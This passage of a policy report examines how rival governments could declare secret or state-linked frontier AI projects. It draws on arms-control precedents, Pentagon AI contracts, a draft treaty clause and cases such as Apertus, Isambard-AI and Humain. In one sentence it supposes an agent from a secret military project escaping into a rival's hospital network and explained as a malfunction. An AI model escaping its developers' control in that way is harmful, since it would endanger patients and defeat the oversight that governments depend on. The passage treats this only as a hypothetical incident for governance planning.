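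Rappert and Gould asked officials and other experts why. Their interviewees thought fewer than a tenth of delegates knew about the programme. Some doubted that weapons meant for a government's domestic opponents counted as "offensive" under the convention. Others thought the matter was over, or did not want to embarrass a country that had become one of the convention's more helpful members. The interviews were few, but they suggest that delegates trusted South Africa because of its new government and its conduct, and that the form had little to do with it. A government whose rivals already distrust it could not count on the same leniency.

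### Notice and a limited exemption for submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most states to make nuclear weapons, but it does not forbid them to power submarines with reactors. These states must let the IAEA apply safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections, to their nuclear material in peaceful use. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, includes a procedure for taking material out of safeguards for a permitted military use. Paragraph 14 has four parts:

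1. The state tells the agency about the activity. It confirms that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use it for nuclear weapons while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the agency agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.
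3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
4. The agency's agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, explains how the drafters arrived at this balance. The IAEA's director general first proposed requiring its Board of Governors, a group of member states, to approve each arrangement. The negotiators objected that the NPT allowed such military uses, so no government should be able to block one because it disliked the purpose. They also wanted the agency to agree quickly.

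Paragraph 14 sets no fixed limit on how much material a state can exempt. The state has to report how much is outside safeguards but may take out as much as the submarines need. The agency's older safeguards rules, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, were stricter in a similar situation. A state could suspend safeguards while it processed or tested material, but for no more than one "effective kilogram" of plutonium or enriched uranium at a time. This measure gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium.

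After more than 50 years, no state has completed a paragraph 14 arrangement. Australia is negotiating one for the submarines it will acquire under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil is in talks about its own submarine programme under a similar article in the safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina. South Korea asked to begin talks in September 2026 and held a first technical meeting with the IAEA on 8 October, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

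South Korea has already revealed a good deal about its submarine programme without giving away the reactor design. The IAEA sent its first report on the programme to member states in November. According to the report, Korea will design and build the reactors and make the fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, whereas weapons typically use uranium enriched to more than 90%. Korea's neighbours also know that it wants to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s. They can plan around these facts and ask about any changes.

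But giving notice also gives rivals an opening to object. China has repeatedly put the AUKUS submarines on the agenda of the agency's board, and in November 2026 it objected to the Korean talks as well. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China's ambassador argued that the board and all the member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the United Kingdom accused China of trying to sow doubt and promised that Australia's arrangement would go to the board "for appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the board could reject it.

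Some objections concern the material rather than the politics. *INFCIRC/1293*, a 2025 IAEA circular reporting the views of panellists and commentators, points out that AUKUS would transfer a large amount of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, calls paragraph 14 a loophole because inspectors lose track of the fuel once normal safeguards stop. This is a serious weakness, since a state could divert the fuel during that time. But the IAEA would at least know how much material was supposed to be in the submarines, and could ask for it when they came out of service.

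### A general exclusion for national security

The United States has a much broader exemption in its version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Article 1.b lets it exclude cases where applying the protocol would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related locations or information. The protocol doesn't define that phrase or give the agency any part in interpreting it, so the American government alone decides what it covers. When the Senate approved the protocol in 2004, it required the president to certify that there would be regulations on using the exclusion. Those regulations may lead officials to apply the exclusion more consistently, but they give foreign governments no say in its use.

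Suppose an American weapons laboratory is studying a new way to enrich uranium. The protocol would normally require the United States to declare state-funded research of this kind, but officials could leave it out on national security grounds without telling the agency. Because the published agreement allows such exclusions, the agency would know that the list might be incomplete, but not whether the United States had excluded such a project or had none.

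Little is known about how the United States has used this right since the protocol took effect in 2009, and there is no public count of the exclusions. That year the government accidentally published online the list of sites and activities it planned to declare, but readers can't tell from it what officials left out.

The exclusion also depends on the United States being a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, which means the agency is not trying to establish that it has no weapons programme. The standard protocol does not give this exclusion to states without nuclear weapons. They can ask for managed access, meaning inspection under limits that protect secrets, but the limits must still allow the agency to check that there is no undeclared nuclear work. If two rivals both had the American exclusion and each could apply it to any project it considered important for security, both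 could leave every sensitive project off the lists they exchanged without breaking the rules.

### Reporting chemical protection without the details

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets states develop masks, detectors, antidotes and other protection. Under Article X, paragraph 4, every member must report each year on its national programmes for protective purposes to the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. Members agreed on a form for these reports only in 2004, seven years after the convention took effect.

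The report is a general description, so a state can say that its army develops detectors for nerve agents without saying which agents they fail to detect. A state can also mark information it gives the OPCW as confidential. The convention's Confidentiality Annex then restricts who may see it, and OPCW staff get access only if their work requires it. The IAEA's older safeguards rules similarly barred the agency from passing what it learned to other states, except for summary lists that its board could publish and further details that the states concerned agreed to release.

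The convention allows a state some secrecy about how it would protect its soldiers, but very little about the chemicals themselves, such as nerve agents. A state may have no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, Schedule 1, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. It must declare the facilities that make these chemicals for protective purposes, and the OPCW inspects them. Because of a budget deficit, the OPCW completed only 197 of its 293 planned inspections in 2001, but Zanders and colleagues report that it carried out all 19 planned for Schedule 1 facilities and one more.

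A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, and the other state must answer within ten days. Ralf Trapp, a former OPCW official, wrote in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's discussion that some states use bilateral contacts to clarify declarations, and that two review conferences had reported satisfactory results. The states involved have an interest in reporting success, and other members may never learn what was asked.

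A member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Managed access matters most in these inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to chemicals relevant to the convention. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question in another way. For example, it could keep a laboratory closed but let them test the waste water for traces of nerve agent.

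No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. States have practised these inspections, but exercises cannot show how a government with something to hide would behave, or whether the accusing state would believe an inspector who had seen only part of the building.

### Places that inspectors may not enter

The Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information, lets states protect secrets by closing certain places to inspectors. A state can ask to inspect an area of another's territory, and the host need not accept more than three such inspections a year. The inspectors can travel through the area and look around, but the host may keep them out of restricted areas and sensitive points, including defence installations, as well as off ships and out of military vehicles and aircraft.

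The document says that restricted areas should be "as limited as possible" in number and size. A host cannot restrict land where it could hold a military exercise large enough to require notice, except for small installations within it. For example, it can close a bunker on a training ground but not the whole training ground. If the host turns inspectors away from an area, they can record it in the report that goes to all participating states.

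Limits on where inspectors can go suit armies because tanks and troops have to leave their barracks to fight, and inspectors can see them when they do. These limits are less useful for research, since a laboratory can do all its work inside the restricted building. Even with access restricted, a state that named the building would show its rivals where to direct their questions.

The Vienna Document also lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity within 48 hours, but gives it no way to make the other state answer or withdraw. In February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to explain its troop movements near the border. Russia did not reply, which showed Ukraine that it did not want to explain itself, and it invaded less than two weeks later.

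### What other states learn and what they can ask

The five methods give other governments very different amounts of information about what is missing.

| Method | Do others learn that something is missing? | Is the exclusion limited? | Can others question it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence on the biodefence form | Only through a leak or their own intelligence | No | Yes, but only if they already suspect something |
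| Paragraph 14 | Yes; the state must tell the IAEA | To a permitted military use, for as long as it lasts; no limit on quantity | The IAEA can negotiate timing and reporting, but not the military purpose |
| National security exclusion in the US Additional Protocol | Only that exclusions are possible | To national security, as the United States judges it; no time limit | The IAEA can ask, but the United States decides |
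| Report on chemical protection | They learn that a programme exists, but not all its details | The most dangerous chemicals remain subject to limits and inspection | Yes, with a ten-day deadline and a right to request an inspection |
| Restricted areas under the Vienna Document | Yes, when the host refuses entry | To areas that should be few and small | Inspectors can report a refusal but cannot force entry |

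Article V of the biological convention requires members to consult one another about problems, but it gives them no way to decide when a state has answered properly. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet Union gave one and considered its duty done, but the United States rejected it. The American suspicion was right, because the anthrax had escaped from an illegal military laboratory. A deadline for replying would not have prevented the false answer. Filippa Lentzos, another contributor to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's discussion, uses the case to argue for a regular meeting at which members would review the forms together. Such a meeting would have let other states hear the evidence.

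There is fairly good evidence that states can often reveal a sensitive programme's existence without revealing its secrets. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report on military protection every year, though to an agency rather than directly to their rivals, and South Korea has announced its submarine programme long before it has a submarine. In a draft code of conduct for biodefence, which Rosenberg reprints, non-governmental organisations similarly accepted that results might have to stay confidential but wanted states to disclose the types and locations of the work.

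There is much less evidence about trust. Clear Vision and Bacchus suggest that silently omitting a project is a bad strategy, but the record includes only the omissions that were discovered. Other governments may have left projects off their forms for decades without consequences. There is also little evidence that the more open methods would hold up in a serious dispute, since no state has yet taken submarine fuel out of safeguards under paragraph 14 and no challenge inspection has tested managed access.

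## What to declare about classified military and intelligence AI

Military secrecy can cover very different kinds of AI work. An intelligence agency may install a commercial model on a secret network and use it much as any office would, or pay the developer to adapt the model with secret data. A government may also have its own frontier model trained in secret. By December 2026, there was good public evidence that governments had installed commercial models and some that they had adapted them, but none that they had secretly trained a frontier model.

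### Commercial models on American secret networks

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies, where the model could read secret files but not learn from them. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said in June 2024 it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on the US government's classified networks.

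In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon's digital and AI office said they would help it develop agents for military, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025). At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $200 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the size of the contracts does not rule out a frontier training run. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. These seem to involve more modest work, on prototypes of AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to combat.

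The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down in February 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". President Trump told the federal government to stop using the company's models. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products. A California court struck down one designation in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 in September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

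On 27 February, OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks. On 1 May, the Pentagon named eight suppliers, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Their products would run on networks at Impact Level 6, which holds information up to secret (Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026)), and at the more restricted Level 7. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake (Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)).

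The Pentagon is a user when it installs a finished model, so the installation needs no separate project entry. Neither does GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which has had more than 1.7 million users (Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026)). A large supply contract still counts as a lesser state link for the developer.

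The dispute also shows a flaw in the combination rule. An order about who may use a model is enough by itself to require a full entry, so the supply chain designation would put Anthropic on the list just as the Pentagon was cutting ties with it. A drafter should exclude decisions about what the government and its contractors buy for government work. The restrictions on foreign users of Mythos and Fable, which Harris and Cho date from 12 to 30 June, would still count because they affected Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic would therefore still need a full entry for 2026.

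The United States has therefore already published the names of its suppliers and the classification levels of the networks. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, examined the May announcement within six weeks. The government has disclosed much less about what the military does with the models. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about how little the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about these uses. A declaration of projects would not need to include them.

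### Models adapted for secret work

The evidence that the Pentagon has commissioned special versions of commercial models is incomplete. One contract document described "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the final contract does not contain the refusal phrase. The February agreement has a section on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out its text.

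Under the combination rule, a contract to develop a model for the government requires a full entry. OpenAI would therefore move from a short entry to a full one if the hidden section commits it to further training for the Pentagon, but not if the section covers only testing. An official with the contract could find out which is true in minutes, but foreign readers have no way to check.

Nothing in these documents shows that OpenAI trained a model on classified data. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure data centres where companies could train models on such data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays the report, officials wanted to test the idea first with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. There is no public confirmation that training on classified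 data has begun.

Such training would probably fall well below the technical threshold. Training a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on a trillion tokens of secret documents would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. However, the third technical condition covers any model that matches a listed model in government tests, and an adapted copy will usually match its parent. To avoid a separate entry for every copy, the parent's entry could include a yes-or-no line on whether a government has had the model adapted for classified use. A copy would need its own entry only if the extra training exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

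Developers may keep some control over models on secret networks. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared employees involved. The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's designation thought it significant that the company had trained Claude Gov, its government version, and could in theory send updates. A government's entry should therefore name both the developer and the ministry, since a foreign government dealing with an incident might need both.

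### What is known about China

Unlike the United States, China does not announce who supplies its secret networks, so outsiders rely largely on procurement notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese armed forces from 2023 and 2024. Most of the suppliers that won more than one contract reported no state ownership. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

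These notices are good evidence that Chinese military units want to use domestic models, but weaker evidence of what they have installed. A tender may never lead to a purchase, and the armed forces are unlikely to publish notices for their most secret work. The notices are also weak evidence of any relationship between DeepSeek and the military. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a unit can run the model on a closed network, or hire another company to install it, without DeepSeek's involvement. A drafter should count a contract with DeepSeek as a state link, but not a tender that merely mentions its model.

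There is also evidence that existing models are being adapted for military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT from an open model by the American company Meta, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record had 1,000 tokens, one training pass through this data would take less than a millionth of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

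There is no public evidence that either country's government has secretly trained a frontier model or had one trained for it. This is weak reassurance, because a government would try to keep such a project secret. The classified part of the Genesis Mission shows that the United States has an agency with the computers to train such a model and an interest in doing so, but not that the agency has trained one.

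### Exclusions in existing AI agreements

Most international rules on AI leave out military work. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever develops or runs them. The EU had a legal reason for this, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. That reason applies to the EU regulating an army's software, not to whether two rival governments should tell each other about a project.

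If a declaration copied the European wording, it would cover a commercial model that the military also used, because the model's use would not be exclusively military. It would exclude a frontier model that a defence ministry trained for itself, so the list would omit the projects that worry other governments most. The exclusion would end if the ministry later released its model for civilian use, but by then the project might be several years old.

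The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has a broader exclusion. It does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still comply with international law. This wording lacks the EU's "exclusively", so a state using it could leave a largely commercial project out of a declaration. OpenAI and SoftBank promised that Stargate would help protect America's national security, so an American official could leave it out under the Council of Europe's wording but not under the EU's.

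The instruments that do cover military AI deal with conduct. More than 50 states, not including China, have endorsed the US-led 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The declaration calls for senior oversight of high-risk uses, testing, and the ability to shut down a system that misbehaves. States also agree to publish appropriate information about how they carry out these measures, but they decide what is appropriate and do not have to list their projects. The presidents' understanding at Shenzhen also dealt with conduct, specifically the role of humans in military decisions.

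The UN General Assembly has also dealt with military AI separately. In 2024 it adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI and a Chinese-led one on helping countries build AI skills, both limited to non-military AI. That December it adopted a resolution on military AI, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and a 2025 resolution provided for informal talks in Geneva. None of these resolutions requires a state to report a programme, so a drafter who wants secret projects on the list will have to write the provision from scratch.

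### Four ways to handle a secret project

Suppose the defence ministry of Tavland, the invented country with the Calder Programme, is also secretly training a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Tavland could handle this project in four ways in its declaration to its rival, Norland.

| Option | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | No entry. The list contains only the Calder Programme. |
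| Declare an omission | "Tavland has left at least one project off this list for reasons of national security." |
| Existence-only entry | "Project 2. Responsible body: Ministry of Defence, with a telephone number answered day and night. Largest training run this year or planned for next year: 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP." |
| Confidential entry to Norland alone | "Project 2. Responsible body: Ministry of Defence, with a named official. Largest training run: about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at one site in Tavland. Purpose: intelligence analysis and cyber defence. Contractors take part." |

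Leaving the project out protects the most information for as long as the project stays secret. If the rules allow the exclusion, Tavland has not lied, but Norland cannot tell whether a short list is complete or has a large gap. If the rules do not allow it, Tavland risks the kind of embarrassment the United States faced after the discovery of Clear Vision and Bacchus, biodefence projects it had left off its forms.

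With a notice of omission, Norland at least knows not to treat the list as complete. But it cannot tell whether the missing project is a frontier training run or something much smaller, and it has nobody to call about it. Cautious officials might also include the notice every year, whether or not they had omitted anything, just as American agencies often refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. To make the notice informative, the rules should allow it only when at least one omitted project passes the technical test.

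The existence-only entry gives Norland a rough idea of the project's size and a contact. The range is wide enough to conceal the project's exact size, since a 90-day run could use anywhere from about 32,000 to 320,000 H100s. If even the agency in charge is secret, its parent ministry can serve as the contact. The project should keep the same reference number every year, and Tavland should report when it closes, so that Norland does not mistake a cancelled project for a newly hidden one.

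Projects within a factor of ten of the largest declared run need fuller entries, but this relative threshold is harder to apply when a run's size is declared as a range. If a secret project has the largest run, the parties should set the threshold from the lower end of its range. Otherwise a state could raise the threshold by entering a high range for a secret project, which would reduce the detail that others had to give. Existence-only entries would be exempt from the fuller form.

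India and Pakistan provide a precedent for confidential entries between hostile neighbours. Under an agreement signed in 1988, they have exchanged unpublished lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, and have continued through several military crises. In the first year, each side reportedly thought the other had left out a uranium enrichment plant, so the exchange did not depend on either believing the other's list was complete. The agreement also forbids attacks on the listed sites, which gives each government a reason to list its installations.

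A defence ministry might still find this option the hardest to accept, because it most wants to keep the project secret from Norland. The entry would also not help other countries that one of Tavland's agents might harm. Technology may eventually let Norland check some of the details without seeing the rest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters that detect tampering, and data centres that rival states would build and guard together. But experts disagree on whether verification built into the hardware could work between states.

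The existence-only entry is the best of the four for a secretly trained frontier model. It gives other governments the information they most need in an emergency, and a state can send it to every party without revealing the project's purpose. Two governments that trusted each other enough could add a confidential entry.

### The military's objections

Even a short entry reveals priorities, as officers could object. A rival that sees a second defence project on the list will know that the ministry has decided to invest in frontier AI. But the Pentagon has already announced that it wants an "AI-first fighting force" and named its suppliers. The entry also omits whether the model is for planning supplies, breaking into networks or choosing targets, and an enemy would find that more useful to know.

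The objection about **budgets** is stronger. An existence-only entry lists no budget, but a reader can estimate one from the computing range. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP costs between $140 million and $1.4 billion. The United States already publishes its total intelligence spending each year without saying what most of it buys, so its agencies can tolerate some disclosure of this kind. A country with only one secret project would reveal more, because the range would apply to that project alone.

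An entry could also create **targets for spying**. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other sensitive information. Leaving out the site and the laboratory's name reduces the risk. A rival's intelligence service will already be watching the defence ministry and the leading AI companies, so it would learn little about where to look from seeing the ministry named. But if the rival didn't know the project existed, its spies would learn from the entry that there was something to find, however it was worded.

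Declaring a project could help the military explain an accident. Shoker and colleagues argue that other governments are more likely to believe an incident was an accident if the state had already disclosed the weakness in its military model that caused it. An existence-only entry discloses no weaknesses, but it could also make the state's explanation more believable. If an agent from Project 2 escaped into Norland's hospital network, Tavland could call it a malfunction in a project it had already declared. Without the entry, Tavland would have to admit the project existed and ask Norland to believe its explanation at the same time.

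### Whether a secret training run could stay hidden

How much a state gains by not declaring a project's existence depends on how long the project would stay secret. Large training runs need chips, electricity and specialists, and other governments can watch for all three. The following estimates assume a 90-day run on H100s at 40% utilisation, with the same power use per chip as Tavland's Orvik centre.

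| Training computation | Chips | Power | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 5 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 50 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 490 megawatts | $1.4 billion |

A 490-megawatt site is easy to notice because it needs extensive cooling and either large power lines or its own power station. The chips are also relatively easy to trace, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A frontier project might need only a few hundred researchers, but colleagues notice when well-known specialists stop publishing or leave for jobs they cannot discuss.

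A government may be able to hide a project from the public but not from its main rival. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were building, yet Soviet spies were reporting on it well before the first test. Smaller programmes have been better hidden. The United States first flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988, although journalists had long suspected that it existed.

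A rival that finds a large data centre still has to guess its purpose. If it sees a 490-megawatt site on a military base with no matching entry in the state's declaration, it will probably guess something alarming. Hiding the existence of a project this large protects little and may provoke the reaction the military wants to avoid.

A project training a model with 10^25 FLOP, however, might stay hidden for years, because it would use about five megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Declaring it would therefore give up a real secret. As training becomes more efficient, sites this small will also produce more capable models. Other governments will then find it harder to discover such projects on their own and will depend more on honest declarations.

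This difference suggests a compromise if defence ministries refuse to declare every secret project above the ordinary threshold. Existence-only entries could be compulsory above 10^26 FLOP, where a rival has a good chance of noticing the site anyway. Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a state could give only a notice of omission. Some capable models would then have no proper entry, and their number would grow as training became more efficient, so the parties should agree from the start on a date for lowering the 10^26 limit.

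## Writing the rule and trying it on other countries' projects

The draft below puts the earlier choices into an eight-paragraph text that two governments could sign. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation, and the detailed rules for counting computation would go in an annex.

### A draft clause

1. Scale. Each party shall list every project that develops or runs general-purpose AI and meets one of these conditions: (a) it has used, or plans to use next year, more than 10^25 FLOP to train one model; (b) it has the main use of a site that can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit speed; (c) a government has restricted access to its model because of what the model can do, or a government's tests show that the model matches a listed one in several fields. Linked sites that can train one model together count as one site. If no project has the main use of a site built mainly for AI,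 its operator shall list it.
2. Full entries. A project needs a full entry if a state controls or directs it, has a contract for it to develop a model for the state, or holds a special right of access or veto over it. It also needs one if states have any two lesser links to it: funding of $100 million or 5% of the cost; 5% of the shares; land, data or computing on terms that others could not get; a large supply contract; or orders restricting its staff because of their AI work. The parties shall add their links together and count each government decision once.
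3. Short entries. For every other such project based on its territory, a party shall make every reasonable effort to give the developer's name, the location and a contact.
4. Unit. One entry covers one line of models under one responsible body. It includes a sheet for each site that does at least 10% of the project's computing, or that devotes at least 25% of its own computing to the project. A party shall add a note on any umbrella programme that other governments know by name.
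5. Secrecy. A party may replace an entry with the name of the responsible body, a telephone number and a range for the computation. Until 1 January 2030, it may give only a notice of omission for a secret project below 10^26 FLOP.
6. Review. The parties shall exchange lists every year and review the numbers every two years. The old numbers apply until the parties agree on new ones.
7. Questions. A party may ask about an entry, or about a site that has none. The other party shall reply within 30 days by correcting its list or explaining why the list is right.
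8. Meaning. "State" includes regional and local authorities, the companies and funds they control, and any organisation whose instructions public officials must follow. Listing a project does not mean accepting responsibility for its conduct.

Each element has a serious alternative, and it is fairly easy to guess who would ask for it.

| Element | Main alternative | Who would prefer the alternative |
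|---|---|---|
| Scale: 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, as in California and New York | Countries with fewer chips, whose developers could drop off the list |
| State link: a combination of ties | Control only | The United States, and companies that fear losing foreign customers |
| Short entries for private projects | None | Governments with no law requiring companies to report |
| Unit: a line of models, with site sheets | Sites only | Intelligence services, which can check sites by satellite |
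| Secrecy: an existence-only entry | A general national security exclusion without notice | Defence ministries in every country |
| Review: old numbers stay until replaced | Numbers that fall by a fixed factor each year | Governments that worry most about small, efficient models |

The secrecy paragraph is most likely to be lost in negotiation, because both defence ministries would want the same weaker wording. For most other paragraphs, at least one side has a reason to defend the draft.

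### Five more projects

Apertus, a language model released in September 2025, is the simplest case. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology built it with the national supercomputing centre, so the state link is obvious. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold, so Switzerland would not have to declare it. A successor with 112 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would pass the threshold.

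The British government paid about £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Its 5,448 Nvidia chips are about as fast as H100s and could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 8-bit speed. That is a third of what the site test requires, so the machine stays off the list. But a user who had all of it for two months could train a model above 10^25 FLOP, so the university should ask anyone with a very large allocation about their plans.

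Humain is state-controlled under any definition, because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns it and the crown prince chairs it. Its 34-billion-parameter Arabic model, ALLaM, would reach the threshold only if it were trained on about 49 trillion tokens, which is unlikely. However, Humain's first order from Nvidia was for 18,000 Blackwell chips. At the 8-bit speed assumed for Argonne's machines, these could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the site would pass once they were running. Humain also plans to host other companies, including xAI. If xAI were the main user of a site, the United States would make the main entry and Saudi Arabia would supply the site sheet.

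| Project | Scale | State link | Unit | Declare? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactory | Passes when built | Public money; probably reserved computing | One site, or several linked ones | Not for 2026; probably a full entry later | Which state files the entry |
| Apertus | 63% of the training threshold | Public institutes | One line of models | No | The size of the next version |
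| Isambard-AI | A third of the site threshold | Public funding and a public purpose | One site | No | What its largest users train |
| Sarvam, funded by the IndiaAI Mission | Published model too small; computing allocation large enough | Public computing; possibly a commission | One line of models | Not on public evidence | Both the scale and the terms |
| Humain | Passes once its chips are running | State ownership | A site now, models later | Yes, full, once the site passes | Who uses the chips |

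The least certain are the gigafactory and the Indian model.

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are large computing sites that companies would build with public support. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, bids were due by 12 November 2026, the Commission expects to decide by early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. No gigafactory therefore belongs on a list for 2026.

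When an EU AI gigafactory opens, it will probably pass the site test. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that a smaller gigafactory must start with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory" and then triple that number. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts Germany's JUPITER at 24,000 chips. If JUPITER is the benchmark, even the first phase could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days with chips no faster than H100s. The rule for larger sites is less clear because the Commission's announcement, as relayed by StartupCafe's *7 gigafabrici de inteligență artificială (AI) vor fi înființate în Europa*, calls for "up to" twice as many chips in the first phase, which is a maximum where one would expect a minimum.

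Public money is the clearest state link. A smaller site can get up to €500 million from the EU and a larger one up to €1 billion, and national governments must match it. Officials say the public share will not exceed 35% of the investment, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays Politico's reporting. But much of this money has not been committed yet. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) put the amount committed at about €1 billion, while Antena 3 reports pledges of about €3 billion from 18 governments. An official should enter the amounts in the signed contracts.

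The public bodies will pay by buying computing time in advance, so the contracts will also decide whether they have a special right of access. If the contracts reserve chips for users the public bodies choose, the site needs a full entry. If the public bodies buy time at the market price like any other customer, the purchase is one lesser link, and a short entry is enough unless a public body also holds shares or supplies land.

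Deciding who should file is harder. The rules allow a gigafactory to spread over several countries, and ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* describes a group, AIGF Northern, that wants to link existing sites across the Nordic and Baltic states. Five linked sites with 6,000 H100s each would pass the site threshold together, though each alone would fall well short of it. Because each host knows only about its own site, the state from which managers run the consortium should make the main entry, and the hosts should supply the site sheets. The EU could also file for all of them, since the IAEA guidelines already allow regional bodies to be parties to safeguards agreements.

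A jointly owned laboratory would raise the same question. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized countries pool their computing, researchers and data to build frontier models. If ten governments each paid a tenth of the cost, none would control the project alone. But the clause adds their links together, so the project would need a full entry. The partnership agreement should name the state that files it.

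The Indian case is uncertain on both tests. In April 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, more than twice the training threshold. But a developer also uses its chips for experiments and for several models. Sarvam's largest published model has 105 billion parameters and uses only a fraction of them for each token, so it probably took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train. An official would have to ask Sarvam what it is training next.

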